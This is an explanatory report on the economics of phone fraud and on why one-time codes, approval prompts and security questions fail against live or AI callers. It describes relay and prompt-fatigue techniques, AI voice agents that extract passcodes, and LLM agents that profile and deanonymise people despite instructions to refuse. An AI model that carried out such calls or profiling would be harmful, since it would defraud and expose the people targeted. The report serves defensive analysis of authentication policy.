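Parts of the Odido case suggest that suitable callers are still scarce. The caller had to pass as a Dutch colleague, and Antoniuk's *Dutch police trace Odido telco cyberattack to suspected local accomplice* reports police evidence that Dutch criminals took part. Hart van Nederland's *Odido-hackers dreigen met nieuwe aanval na vrijgeven stem verdachte* (2026) reports that after the police released a recording of the suspect's voice, ShinyHunters called him "our employee" and offered to pay for a lawyer. This may be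 bravado, but a gang with plenty of such callers would have less reason to look after one.

The stolen records are also useful for further calls. *Odido added to Checkyourhack* warned customers that anyone holding the data could convincingly pose as an Odido employee. Calling all six million people for as long as ViKing's test calls lasted would take 200 Dutch speakers more than a year, if they spent a third of their working hours talking. At ViKing's prices, the same calls would cost about $2.3 million if the software worked as well in Dutch, though most people would hang up long before the end. A human gang could extort Odido easily enough, but could not call most of its customers.

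### Callers who were already cheap

Some gangs don't pay wages at all. SecureWorld's *AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* reports that cryptocurrency investment fraud produced 61,559 complaints to the FBI in 2025, and that organised criminals in Southeast Asia run much of it with trafficked workers. The average loss was about $117,000, which would pay for 58,000 hours of work at $2 an hour, Heiding's example wage for the Philippines. Even if 99 out of 100 attempts failed, a gang could spend more than 500 hours on each attempt before wages used up the takings. Gangs must still pay to house and guard forced workers, but savings on labour can hardly decide whether this fraud is profitable.

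A gang of 200 callers paid $2 an hour could make a short call to everyone in a city of a million in about eleven weeks, for $182,000 in wages. Wages alone therefore can't explain why most people who would fall for such a call never receive one.

The sceptic's case is weaker on who those callers are and how many of them one gang can manage. Garg and Dev cite earlier research that gangs with a single leader tend to have at most 100 to 230 members, and that bigger ones need a hierarchy with several leaders. Software doesn't count towards that limit, so a small gang could make as many calls as a large one. Language also restricts who can call whom. McKenzie says that a generic middle American accent is now trivial to synthesise and costs pennies. That removes an obstacle for call centres abroad that cheap wages never removed. SecureWorld adds that the Southeast Asian operations already use AI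 to build trust faster and run more scams at once. In these operations, AI makes workers more productive without replacing them.

### How much fraud is automated?

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of scam calls that use software instead of a human speaker. The closest official number is the FBI's count of complaints that mention AI, which first appeared in its report for 2025. The complaint totals below come from PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* and FOX 7 Austin, and the investment figures come from iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

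| FBI figures for 2025 | Total | Linked to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Reported losses | $20.877 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Losses to investment scams | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |

The first row counts complaints that mention AI, so it depends on what victims noticed and reported. The FBI says the true figures could be higher. iTnews takes the gap in the last row as a sign that most victims failed to recognise AI, but the gap would look the same if most of the scams didn't use it. Victims may also report AI where there was none, as the listeners in Heiding and colleagues' survey labelled most human voices artificial. And a complaint that mentions AI may concern a fake photograph, a cloned voice or a chatbot, so even an accurate count would not show how many complaints involved automated calls.

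Complaints also cover only some fraud. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) gives a total about seven times the FBI's, while Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) cites estimates of more than $500 billion a year. Herley warned in 2014 that widely quoted estimates of cybercrime losses rested on bad statistics and were wrong by orders of magnitude. The wide range of current figures gives little reason to think the estimates have improved.

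Surveys of companies give much higher percentages because they measure how many companies had at least one incident. The research firm Gartner surveyed 297 heads of cybersecurity between March and May 2026. Forty-one percent reported at least one deepfake incident on an employee's audio call in the previous year, and 36 percent reported one on a video call, according to Gibson (2026), in *Social engineering with deepfakes on the rise*. Despite that title, the figures had not risen from a year earlier, when Gartner's *Why CIOs Can't Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025) gave 43 and 37 percent from a similar survey of 302 leaders. Differences that small are within sampling error.

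In Gartner's figures, a company that received one fake call in a year counts the same as one that received a thousand, so the figures could stay flat while the number of calls multiplied. They also don't measure whether anyone fell for the call. Gibson writes of "incidents", whereas Kobie (2026), in *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*, describes the same results as "attempts". A deepfake call may also involve a person speaking through a cloned voice, which saves the attacker no labour.

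Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that combining fake text messages with voice calls succeeded 40 percent more often than ordinary email phishing, according to *Deepfakes attacks on the rise* (Page, 2026). That helps explain why attackers want more callers, but it doesn't show how many of the callers were software. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks that were faster and cheaper but not novel. This supports the economic argument, but the report covers hacking in general and doesn't measure phone fraud.

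This evidence is consistent with people still doing most of the talking on fraud calls, but it's too coarse to rule out rapid growth in automated calls from a small base.

### What stays scarce when talk is cheap

Cash-out would remain a limit even if conversation cost nothing. The condition for a profitable call, p × G > c, hides the cost of cashing out inside the gain G. Separating it gives

p × (kA − m) > c

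where A is the amount taken, k is the share left after the mules' commission, and m is the cost of arranging the exit for one theft. When c falls to zero, the condition becomes A > m / k, so some accounts are still too small to rob.

Suppose a money mule keeps 10 percent of each theft, costs $300 to recruit and lasts for two thefts. The thief then receives 90 percent of each theft and spends $150 on recruitment for it, so with free calls the smallest worthwhile theft is $167. If calls cost 38.5 cents each, as ViKing's did, and one in 100 succeeds, the minimum rises to $209, so making calls free would change little. If only one in 1,000 succeeds, the minimum is $594, and free calls would expose accounts holding between $167 and $594. The recruitment cost is invented, but whatever its value, cheaper calls matter most where few people fall for them and balances are modest.

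Phone lines limit attackers less, since one gang can run its software on many lines at once. Herley mentioned an old proposal to discourage spam with a small charge per message, and calls could be charged for in the same way. But a charge of 10 cents a call would raise ViKing's costs by only about a quarter, and a household that makes 100 calls a month would pay $10, so the idea suits email better than telephones.

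Volume makes attacks easier to detect. Herley argued that an attack on millions of people is hard to hide and alerts defenders as well as rival criminals. A bank that hears the same story from 500 customers in a week can warn the rest. Detection is harder when victims don't report the fraud, or when software generates a different story for each of them.

The companies that supply the models can also limit fraud by closing criminals' accounts. CallFlow used OpenAI for its dialogue and ElevenLabs for its voice, so either company could have interrupted it. But nobody can withdraw a model that a criminal has downloaded. Heiding and colleagues estimated that calls using Llama, which anyone can download, lost money. Closing accounts will matter less once downloadable models are good enough to make such calls profitable.

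The accounts that become newly worth attacking are therefore mostly those of people with modest sums and an easy way to send them. McKenzie thinks that in early 2026 a "rich tech professional" was worth an individually tailored con, and forecasts that within six to twelve months anyone able to buy a $500 gift card would be. Gift cards fit the formula because the victim makes the payment and no mule is needed, so m is small.

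Ordinary email accounts may also gain value. Herley rated them low because a thief who uses a stolen mailbox to reset a bank password still faces the cash-out problem. Manish Goregaokar, McKenzie's guest, describes a thief who stays in the mailbox unnoticed, slowly gathers information and strikes at the most profitable moment. McKenzie adds that a patient thief could learn from years of archived email where the owner banks, and perhaps predict when the owner will next sell a house. Reading mail that closely used to take a person's time. Carlini and colleagues used models to search Enron employees' mail at a cost of less than a dollar per employee. The thief still needs a mule to cash out, but a single transfer can now be as large as the price of a house.

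## Do one-time passcodes and approval prompts still protect an account?

Many services now ask for a one-time passcode or a tap on an approval prompt as well as a password. These checks still stop nearly all thieves who have only the password, but they do much less against a thief who is on the phone with the account holder.

### Where a code comes from

For a text-message code, the service picks a random number, keeps a copy, sends it to the phone number on file and compares it with what the person types. This method is called out-of-band because the code reaches the person over a second channel, the phone network, rather than through the sign-in page. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the current NIST rules, requires the code to have at least six digits, work only once and expire within ten minutes.

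An authenticator app needs no message. During set-up, the service and the app store the same secret key, K, and from then on each computes the code from that key and the clock. M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011), in *TOTP*, gave the standard formula:

T = ⌊(current Unix time − T₀) / X⌋

TOTP = Truncate(HMAC-SHA-1(K, T))

Unix time is the number of seconds since the start of 1970. T₀ is normally 0 and X is normally 30 seconds, so T rises by one every half-minute. For example, T is 1 at Unix time 59 and 2 at Unix time 60. HMAC-SHA-1 mixes the key with T to produce 20 bytes that nobody can predict without the key. Truncate picks four of those bytes, reads them as a number and keeps the last six digits. M'Raihi and colleagues recommend that the service also accept the code from the previous half-minute, to allow for delays, so a code can work for nearly a minute.

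The service has to keep a copy of every customer's key. A thief who stole those copies could compute everybody's codes, so NIST requires strict controls on access to them.

Both kinds of code have a property that NIST calls replay resistance, meaning that a recorded code stops working once someone has used it or it has expired. Passwords lack this property, so a thief who records one today can use it next month or try it on other sites where the same person may have reused it.

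### The odds of guessing

NIST's limit of 100 failed attempts in a row leaves a guesser about one chance in 10,000, and asking for a fresh text message does not reset the count. Thieves with 100,000 working passwords from a leak could open all 100,000 accounts if the service had no second check. If it also asked for a code, they would open about ten accounts by using every allowed guess on each one, or 20 if the service accepts two app codes at a time. They would also disable the codes on nearly all the other accounts, so the service would almost certainly notice.

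A patient guesser can do somewhat better, because NIST tells services to forget earlier failures when the account holder signs in successfully. If the account holder signs in once a day, the guesser gets 99 attempts a day, or 36,135 a year. The chance of at least one hit in that year is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^36,135 ≈ 3.5%

The attack takes a year on one account, and the thief must already have the password. Services can also lower the limit on failed attempts or impose a growing delay after each failure, which NIST suggests could reach an hour. A limit of ten failures would reduce the chance of success to about 0.3 percent.

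### Why a relay works

The formula for an app code uses only the key and the time, not the website the code is for, the browser signing in or the person typing. A text-message code is no better, since the service only checks whether the number entered matches its own copy.

M'Raihi and colleagues wrote in 2011 that a third party who sees a code before its owner uses it can use it first, and they chose a 30-second window as a compromise between security and convenience. The time limit stops a thief who collects codes for later, but shortening it would do little against one who uses them immediately. That thief needs only a few seconds to type digits heard over the phone, while an honest customer has to find the phone, read the code and enter it.

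NIST therefore does not classify passcodes or out-of-band methods as phishing-resistant. It defines three levels of sign-in security. At the middle level, a service may accept codes but must also offer a phishing-resistant method, such as a passkey. At the top level, the service must require a phishing-resistant method.

### Prompts and prompt fatigue

With an approval prompt, the account holder approves or rejects a login on their registered phone instead of entering a code. The prompt appears once someone has entered the password. There is no code to read out to an attacker, and in Google's 2018 figures prompts stopped more phishers and targeted attackers than texted codes did.

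But a thief who has the password can make a prompt appear at any time, simply by trying to sign in, and needs only one "yes". Prompt fatigue is what happens when the thief does this over and over until the account holder approves a request to make the messages stop. If a person wrongly approves one unexpected prompt in 100, the chance that at least one of n prompts succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 10 percent after ten prompts and 39 percent after 50. The one in 100 is invented, and real people may become more suspicious with each prompt instead of equally likely to give in. But the attack requires no conversation, so a program can carry it out against any number of accounts.

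Some services tried to fix this by showing a number on both the sign-in screen and the phone, and asking the account holder to approve if the two matched. Temoshok and colleagues no longer accept that design, because people approve without comparing. The new rules require the person to transfer the secret from one device to the other, for example by typing the number from the sign-in screen into the app. Picking it from a short list does not count, since a careless tap on one of three numbers would be right a third of the time. Temoshok and colleagues also recommend limiting how many prompts a service sends between successful sign-ins.

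Number entry largely ends prompt fatigue. The number appears on the screen of whoever is signing in, so when a thief tries to sign in, the account holder doesn't know what to type. The thief has to give them the number and persuade them to enter it. A program could get past the old prompt by sending requests until the account holder approved one, but getting past the new prompt normally takes a conversation. This was a large improvement while only people could hold conversations.

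A bank can warn its customers never to tell a caller their passcode, but that rule doesn't protect them when the login uses number entry. The caller gives the victim the number to enter, so someone who follows the rule could still let the thief in without revealing anything.

### Everything except the conversation

By 2026, software had automated most of the work around a fraudulent call. Okta, a company that sells sign-in systems to employers, got an inside view of a criminal product called Work Panel and described it in *Behind the scenes of a vishing operation* (2026). With a few clicks, its users can register a web address, copy a company's sign-in page and put the copy online. Whatever the victim types there appears on a manager's screen, ready to use at the real site. Okta thinks AI coding tools probably helped to build Work Panel, but the evidence is thin, mainly the look of its screens.

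Work Panel does not make calls, so gangs hire people to make them. They recruit partly through advertisements on Telegram and pay callers for each successful theft. The caller gets an employee on the phone and keeps them on the fake page until one of the gang's managers has the password and the code. Okta describes the callers as interchangeable labour. The gangs don't trust them. Callers never see the passwords they help to steal, and an administrator can secretly watch their screens.

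Payment by results puts the cost of failed calls on the caller. Let b be the commission for a success, p the chance of one, and w what the caller could have earned elsewhere in the time a call takes. The caller has reason to carry on only while

p × b > w

At $20 an hour, a caller must earn an average of $3.33 per ten-minute call, so the commission must be at least $67 if one call in 20 succeeds and $667 if one in 200 does. That rules out victims who are hard to persuade or have little worth stealing. At ViKing's rate of $12.70 an hour, the same call would cost $2.12, or about $42 per success at one in 20. The saving is modest, but the gang would no longer have to recruit callers or keep them from stealing the proceeds.

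Okta's *Phishing kits adapt to the script of callers* (January 2026) describes phishing kits designed to support an attacker who is on the phone with the victim. The attacker can change what the victim's browser displays during the call to match what the caller is saying. If the real service is about to send an approval prompt, the attacker can use the fake page to tell the victim to expect it, so the victim may approve a prompt they would otherwise have refused. If the service uses number matching, the caller tells the victim which number to choose or enter. Okta concludes that these kits can get past any sign-in method that is not phishing-resistant. Okta profits from that conclusion because it sells a phishing-resistant product, but the conclusion follows from how codes and prompts work, and NIST also classifies them as not phishing-resistant.

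A live caller can also trick someone into giving an attacker lasting access. Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* describes a kit aimed at Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service for organisations. Okta thinks callers probably use it to trick people into approving the registration of a passkey that belongs to the attacker. Unlike a stolen one-time code, the passkey keeps working until somebody notices it and removes it. A strong sign-in method therefore gives little protection if a weak one is enough to add a new key to the account.

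### The campaign against Microsoft 365 users

*IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access* (Markovic, September 2026) describes a series of thefts that the security company Arctic Wolf was tracking. The callers claim to be from the victim's IT department, say it is time to set up a passkey or another sign-in step, and send a link to a page that looks like the company's own. An operator manually admits each victim to the page, captures the password and the approval, and uses them to obtain a session token, which a service gives a browser after sign-in so that the user doesn't have to sign in again. With the token, the thief can continue without another code.

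The thieves then copy email and documents in bulk. According to Arctic Wolf's *Active Cloud Data Theft and Extortion Campaign Targeting Microsoft 365*, they usually demand money within hours, and they give the company 72 hours to respond. Most of the victims are directors, vice-presidents and other senior staff. Herley's model would predict such targets for an attack that needs a person on every call, because their mailboxes are valuable.

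The callers claim to be helping staff set up passkeys, which would have stopped them if already in use. Companies are telling their staff to move to passkeys, so such a call sounds routine. Arctic Wolf advises employers to tell staff that the IT department will never phone or text them unexpectedly to register a passkey or change how they sign in.

Services can also check where a sign-in comes from, which might have caught some of these thefts even though the codes were correct. The thieves got around such checks by using residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from an ordinary home connection. Arctic Wolf recommends blocking known proxy networks and accepting sign-ins only from company-managed computers. The second measure is harder to evade because it doesn't rely on a code that the victim can read out to a thief.

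Arctic Wolf found hundreds of web addresses that imitated real companies, but Markovic does not say how many companies lost data. In May, Larsen, McLellan and colleagues (2026), writing for Google, had described similar calls by an extortion group using the name BlackFile, one of the names Arctic Wolf connects with the September thefts. In late November, CyberSec24's *Vishing Gang Uses Fake Login Pages to Steal MFA Codes* (2026) reported that another group was still phoning employees for passwords and codes. Okta says this group had apparently dropped the ShinyHunters name, under which criminals extorted Odido, and now calls itself INCEPTION.

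These cases fit a wider shift from email to phone calls. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that voice phishing began 11 percent of the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigated in 2025, while email phishing began only 6 percent. Kutscher links the decline of email phishing to better automated defences. A filter can inspect an email before anyone reads it, but few companies have anything similar for phone calls. Mandiant describes voice phishing as "a live person steering the conversation in real-time", in a passage quoted in North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *‘Vishing’ Is a Growing Social Engineering Threat*. Better filters had pushed attackers towards a method that takes more labour, and they evidently found it worth the effort. Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches.

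### A robocall for one credit, a conversation for two

AnonyMousKIT, a criminal service, sells both the older recorded phone call and a newer call made by an AI agent. Its customers hold stolen Apple devices that they can't resell at full price because Activation Lock ties each device to its owner's account. SOCRadar's *Exposing AnonyMousKIT* describes how the security company found the service's code and records, which a programming error had left open to anyone. For one credit, the service calls the owner, plays a recording and collects the device passcode the owner enters on the keypad. For two credits, an AI agent calls as "Alice from Apple Support" and talks with the owner.

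SOCRadar recovered records of 200 AI calls made between August 2025 and May 2026, nearly all of them to Brazil. They cost $19.24 in total, or 9.6 cents each, which is a quarter of what ViKing's calls cost. The difference is mostly because these calls were so short, with half lasting 22 seconds or less. The victim hung up in 100 calls, 48 ended in silence, 24 went unanswered, and 28 failed because of a busy line or a technical fault.

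In one transcript, the owner of a stolen iPhone gives a software caller the phone's passcode, confirms it, and says that a text message with a link has arrived. Pages of this kind then ask for the Apple account's password and a live one-time passcode. SOCRadar says that the thieves obtained the credentials in this case, so a software caller has extracted a secret from at least one real victim. The Hacker News' *Fake Apple Support AI Calls Target Stolen-Device Owners for Passcodes* (2026) points out that SOCRadar gives no count of the passcodes or codes the service captured. The list of outcomes records only how each call ended, so the victim may already have revealed a secret in some of the calls listed as hang-ups.

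If unlocking a phone is worth $100 to the thief, one success in about 1,000 calls would cover the cost of the calls. But the service's customers made fewer than one AI call a day and stopped making them in May, while its phishing emails continued until the end of July. Either the agent worked badly or email was good enough for people who already had the phone.

### Who has stopped sending codes

Codes sent over the phone network are the only method NIST classifies as "restricted". A service that uses them must warn account holders of the risk, offer an unrestricted alternative and plan for the possibility that NIST will stop accepting them. It should also check for warning signs, such as a new SIM card or a number recently moved to another phone company, since either can mean that a thief now receives the victim's messages. App codes are not restricted, although a caller can relay them just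 as easily. The restriction therefore mainly addresses interception and does little to stop callers from persuading people to share their codes.

Bank regulators have gone further. Banks in the United Arab Emirates began phasing out codes sent by text message and email in July 2025, and some told customers that text-message codes for online card purchases would end on 6 January 2026, according to Gulf News' *UAE banks to end SMS OTPs for online card payments*. Khaleej Times' *No more OTPs* gives 31 March 2026 as the final deadline. Customers now approve payments in the bank's app, often with a fingerprint or a face scan, according to Husain's *UAE banking explained*.

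The Philippine central bank set a deadline of 30 June 2026 for phasing out SMS codes for bank transactions, citing social engineering as a reason, according to Commsrisk's *Philippines to Phase Out SMS OTPs for Bank Transactions*. Banks may still send a code to confirm that a customer owns a phone number but not to authorise sensitive transactions, ManilaShaker reported. Malaysian banks must use an app on one device that the customer has nominated, and India's central bank announced plans in February 2024 to move away from codes, according to Gulf News' *Countries phasing out SMS OTPs for online banking security*. Israel is at an earlier stage. Its central bank was requiring banks and card companies to consider alternatives, NEWSru.co.il's *Банк Израиля требует от кредитных компаний изменить механизмы подтверждения сделок* (2026) reported on 26 November.

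These changes work well against thieves who intercept messages and against robocalls and fake pages that collect codes, but less well against a persuasive caller. A fingerprint shows that the right person approved the request, but in a relay the thief deceives that person into approving it. A caller who can talk someone into reading out a code may also be able to talk them into pressing a finger on a sensor. Regulators who cite social engineering as their reason for the changes have replaced codes with something slightly harder to get by deception.

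Rules on who pays for fraud may matter more in the long run. The UAE's central bank requires banks to compensate customers for fraud losses when a one-time code was the only check, according to *«المركزي» يُلزم البنوك بتعويض المتعرضين لاحتيال نتيجة إرسال «أو.تي.بي» فقط* (المنشاوي, 2026), an article in the newspaper Emarat Al Youm. Philippine banks that miss the deadline may also be liable for customers' losses. Under such rules, the bank that chose the check bears the loss, and it can no longer treat a correct code as proof that the customer was careless.

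### The case for keeping them

Many accounts have only a password, which a program can still easily get past if it has been reused on several sites. Adding a text-message code would make these accounts much safer, since such codes stopped every bot in Google's sample. A service that dropped codes without persuading its customers to adopt something better would expose them to automated attacks in order to protect them from one that requires a conversation.

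Text messages also reach people whom apps do not, because they work on the cheapest mobile phone. NIST even allows a service to ring a landline and read out the code. In its guidelines, it calls restricted methods like these "necessary for some government-to-public applications". It also notes that people in areas with poor mobile coverage can't rely on text messages, so a service has to offer them another method.

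App-only banking has already shut some people out. In October 2026, banks in the UAE blocked app access for customers who had not completed face and eye checks (المنشاوي, 2026, *بنوك توقف التطبيقات الذكية لمتعاملين لم يستكملوا إجراءات «الدخول الرقمي»*). Dutch banks increasingly require an app for tasks customers used to do without a smartphone, and the European Union is preparing protection for people who don't have one (Pospěch, *Banky tlačí klienty do aplikací. EU chystá ochranu pro lidi bez smartphonu*). O'Connor (2026), in *The customer authentication gap banks can't afford to ignore*, argues that multifactor sign-in has made it harder for many disabled customers to reach their accounts, a complaint that applies to codes as well as apps.

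The Philippine rule is a reasonable compromise between these concerns, because it lets banks use a code to confirm that somebody controls a phone number but not to authorise a payment. A bank that follows it can still text customers without smartphones, but it needs another way for them to authorise payments, such as a branch visit or a small device that signs transactions, both of which cost the bank more than a text message.

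## Do knowledge questions still prove anything?

A thief normally needs the account holder's phone or cooperation to use a one-time passcode. But anyone who knows the answer to a knowledge question passes, and the service can't tell how they learned it.

Account holders choose and answer some knowledge questions when they sign up, such as the name of their first school, but friends can often answer these too. A service can also draw questions from records, such as a past address, but anyone who obtains the records can answer them. Questions about the use of the account, such as the amount of the last transaction, have the best chance of still working because only the service and the account holder should know the answers.

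### The odds of guessing a name

The trawling attacker whom Bonneau and colleagues studied in 2010 doesn't research anyone, but guesses "Smith" and moves on to the next account.

The trawler's success depends only on how popular the most popular answers are. List the possible answers from the most to the least common, and let pᵢ be the share of people whose answer is the i-th on the list. The marginal success rate is the chance of being right within β guesses:

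λ_β = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_β

Bonneau and colleagues convert this rate to bits so that they can compare questions with passwords and random codes. They ask how many equally likely answers would give the attacker the same chance, and take the base-2 logarithm of that number:

bits = log₂(β / λ_β)

In one example, a third of people give the same answer, and one person in 18 gives each of the next three most common answers. Guessing those four answers succeeds for half of all accounts (1/3 + 3/18). Four guesses would also succeed half the time against eight equally likely answers, so the question provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits of security. A random six-digit code provides about 20 bits.

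They did not have people's real answers, so they used public statistics on names, pets and places, along with names from 269 million Facebook profiles. The table gives some of their results for three guesses. The last column gives the success rate, which is calculated from their figures in bits.

| Possible answers | Most common | Bits | Accounts opened in three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surnames, South Korea | Kim | 2.7 | 46% |
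| Cities, UK | London | 4.4 | 14% |
| Pet names, Los Angeles | Lucky | 6.5 | 3.3% |
| Surnames, US | Smith | 7.2 | 2.0% |
| High schools, UK | Holyrood | 7.4 | 1.8% |
| Full names, Facebook | John Smith | 14.0 | 0.02% |

Most categories came to about 8 bits or less. At 8 bits, three guesses succeed with probability 3/256, which the researchers give as roughly 1 account in 80. A thief who tried three answers on each of 100,000 accounts would answer correctly on about 1,250. The thief in the previous section, who made 100 guesses at a six-digit code on each account, got into about ten and already had all the passwords. A thief who answers a knowledge question correctly can often reset the password without knowing it.

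Engineers often measure a question's strength by the average uncertainty of its answers, which overstates its resistance to an attacker who tries common answers on many accounts. US surnames have 14.9 bits of uncertainty by this measure because many of them are rare. The attacker never has to guess a rare surname, since they lose nothing by giving up on an account.

A service can make guessing harder by rejecting common answers from some users at registration and asking them a different question. Bonneau and colleagues calculated that rejecting 10 percent of surname answers would add 3.6 bits of security, making three guesses about 12 times less likely to succeed. The service would have to reject "Smith" 94 percent of the time. Rejecting common answers doesn't stop an attacker who looks the answer up.

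### What people answer, and what they forget

In *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*, Bonneau, Caron and colleagues (2015) studied real answers from millions of attempts to recover Google accounts. The answers were even easier to guess than the surname statistics had suggested. In a survey, 37 percent of people who admitted giving false answers said they had wanted to make them harder to guess, but lying made the answers easier to guess because people invent them in predictable ways.

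Honest people also often failed the check. Forty percent of English-speaking users in the United States could not recall their answer when they needed it, while more than 80 percent of people who used a reset code sent by text message succeeded. People were worst at remembering the answers that were potentially hardest to guess, such as their first phone number. The researchers concluded that it was "next to impossible" to find questions that were both secure and memorable.

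In *It's no secret* (2009), Schechter, Brush and Egelman asked participants the questions that AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo! were using to reset webmail passwords, then asked the participants' acquaintances to guess the answers. Acquaintances whom the participants would not have trusted with their password guessed 17 percent correctly. Participants forgot 20 percent of their own answers within six months. Trying the most popular answers was enough to guess 13 percent of them within five attempts, although the researchers attributed this partly to the participants living in the same area.

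These studies gave services good reason to drop the questions before anyone had an AI agent. The questions still had one protection against strangers, who had to spend time on each victim to answer as well as an acquaintance could.

### Automated research on individuals

Some answers were already easy to research. Bonneau and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which researchers deduced the mother's maiden name of at least 30 percent of Texas residents from birth and marriage records. That method works when the answers are in one orderly public source. A first pet or a favourite teacher might appear in a birthday post or an old school newsletter, and until recently only a person could read such material and work out whom it was about.

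In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well an agent does this work. They gave it the name and main affiliation of each of 30 consenting first authors at a computer science conference. The agent searched the web, read the promising pages, examined photographs and used what it found to decide where to search next. The researchers checked every fact by hand.

| | Facts found per person | Correct | Time per person |
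|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

The Gemini version of the agent cost less than $3 a person. Eighteen minutes of a human researcher's time costs about $6 at $20 an hour or 60 cents at $2 an hour, so the agent saved little on each search, and low-paid workers would still be cheaper if they could do the job as well. But the agent found six times as many facts, and a thief can run a thousand copies of it without recruiting anybody.

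Chen and colleagues acknowledge that academics leave an unusual amount of public information about themselves, so they repeated the test with 30 volunteers of different ages and occupations, who checked the results themselves. The agent, now using GPT-4.1, found an average of 68 valid facts about each person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92 percent of what it reported. The same model had scored only 79 percent when the researchers did the checking, so the volunteers may have been more lenient.

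Safeguards in the models had little effect. Even when Chen and colleagues instructed the models to refuse tasks that invade privacy, the models kept working at almost every stage, because each step looked like routine text processing.

Other measurements point the same way:

- **Social media posts.** Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, analysed the public Instagram posts of 200 people and found that 10 to 15 posts each yielded most of the useful personal context. The names of people and organisations were the commonest finds.
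- **Whole profiles.** Casoria and Romano (2026), in *Social-HUMINT*, built profiles from participants' own public accounts. Their system scored 97.3 percent on a measure that combines accuracy and completeness for stated facts, and 4.73 out of 5 for facts it had inferred.
- **Contact details.** According to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a system that Kim and colleagues built in 2025 collected email addresses with 95.9 percent accuracy and phone numbers with 71.4 percent.

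A pseudonym protects personal details less than it used to. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, removed the identifying details and asked an LLM agent who they were. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. People who publish such a link care less about anonymity than most, so the success rate would probably be lower for other users. Lermen and colleagues argue that a skilled investigator could have followed the same clues, but that doing so now costs less.

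### From facts to answers

These studies all measured how well software finds facts about people. None tested how many registered security answers an agent could supply. Carlini and colleagues describe such an attack, in which a model gathers information about a victim from social media and then guesses a password or security answer. They consider it feasible but found no realistic and ethical way to test it.

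There are reasons to expect a high success rate. Bonneau and colleagues cite a collection of about 500 user-written questions, of which 34 percent asked for a person's name, 20 percent for a place and 15 percent for a pet. These systems extract names and places most readily. In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, the agent noticed that a volunteer's weekend posts kept coming from a second city and correctly inferred where the family home was. That could well answer a question about where the volunteer grew up.

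However, most of the facts that Chen and colleagues' agent found concerned people's achievements and online presence, which few security questions ask about. A childhood that ended before social media may have left no trace online. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) warns that many profiling systems have been tested only on tidy data chosen to contain personal details, and would probably do much worse on ordinary posts. That criticism does not apply to Chen and colleagues' agent, which searched the live web.

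Leaked data is the largest gap in the evidence. The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) found that one group of studies on automated collection never tested sources outside the English-language public web, including the dark web, where criminals trade stolen records. For questions drawn from records, stolen records matter more than anything on Instagram. A thief with a copy of the stolen Odido data can look up a customer's date of birth without an AI agent.

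Phoning the account holder may also be the cheapest way to learn the answers to many questions. If an opened account is worth $100, a $3 profile pays for itself when more than three profiles in 100 lead to an account. ViKing's calls cost 38.5 cents each, about an eighth as much, and half of the participants in that experiment told the caller a secret.

A stolen answer is also more useful than a stolen one-time passcode, which the thief must use within minutes. A mother's maiden name never expires, and it works at every service that asks for it. The thief can get it in a conversation that has nothing to do with a bank and use it months later. The victim can't change the name, only the answer registered at each service.

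### What NIST allows

The 2025 NIST guidelines reject knowledge questions for most purposes. In the volume on establishing a new customer's identity, Temoshok and colleagues forbid services from using these questions for verification. They add that knowing a Social Security number, which many American institutions have long asked for, is not evidence of identity.

Temoshok and colleagues do not include knowledge questions among the methods a service may use for signing in. Their guidelines also prohibit services from prompting people to use security questions when they choose a password. For account recovery, the guidelines recognise four methods: a code the account holder saved, a code sent to a registered address, a code sent to a trusted contact, and a repeat of the original identity check.

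The guidelines still allow a service to use knowledge questions in its fraud detection programme. A service may also add its own recovery method, such as a conversation with a member of staff, if it bases the method on a documented risk analysis. The recovery rules do not expressly forbid that person from asking knowledge questions. The guidelines bind only US federal agencies, so a private bank can go on asking for the name of a customer's first pet.

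### What a correct answer is worth

The fraud-detection exception assumes that an answer still tells the service something. How much depends on the impostor. By Bayes' theorem, a correct answer multiplies the odds that the person is genuine by

P(correct, if genuine) / P(correct, if impostor)

Google found that 40 percent of its American users could not recall their answers, which suggests a numerator of about 0.6 for this fraction. The first two rows below use measured success rates for the impostor, and the last two use invented ones.

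| Impostor | Chance of a correct answer | Odds of being genuine multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Trawler with three guesses | 1 in 80 | 48 |
| Acquaintance | 17% | 3.5 |
| Agent that finds most answers | 60% | 1 |
| Agent that finds nearly all answers | 90% | 0.67 |

The figures come from different studies, so only the pattern matters. A correct answer is good evidence that someone isn't guessing, but weak evidence that they aren't an acquaintance of the account holder. If an agent can find the answer as often as the account holder can remember it, the question doesn't help tell them apart. If the agent can find it more often, a correct answer is slight evidence of an impostor.

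### Several questions, or fresher ones

Asking several questions works well against a guesser, since three independent questions would multiply the odds by 48 three times. It works much less well against a thief who has a file on the victim. Suppose a leak covers half of a bank's customers. A thief with the leaked file would pass half the time, whether the bank asked one question or three, because all the answers are in the same file. The thief would pass three questions only one time in eight if the answers were in three unrelated places, each of which the thief had reached for half the customers.

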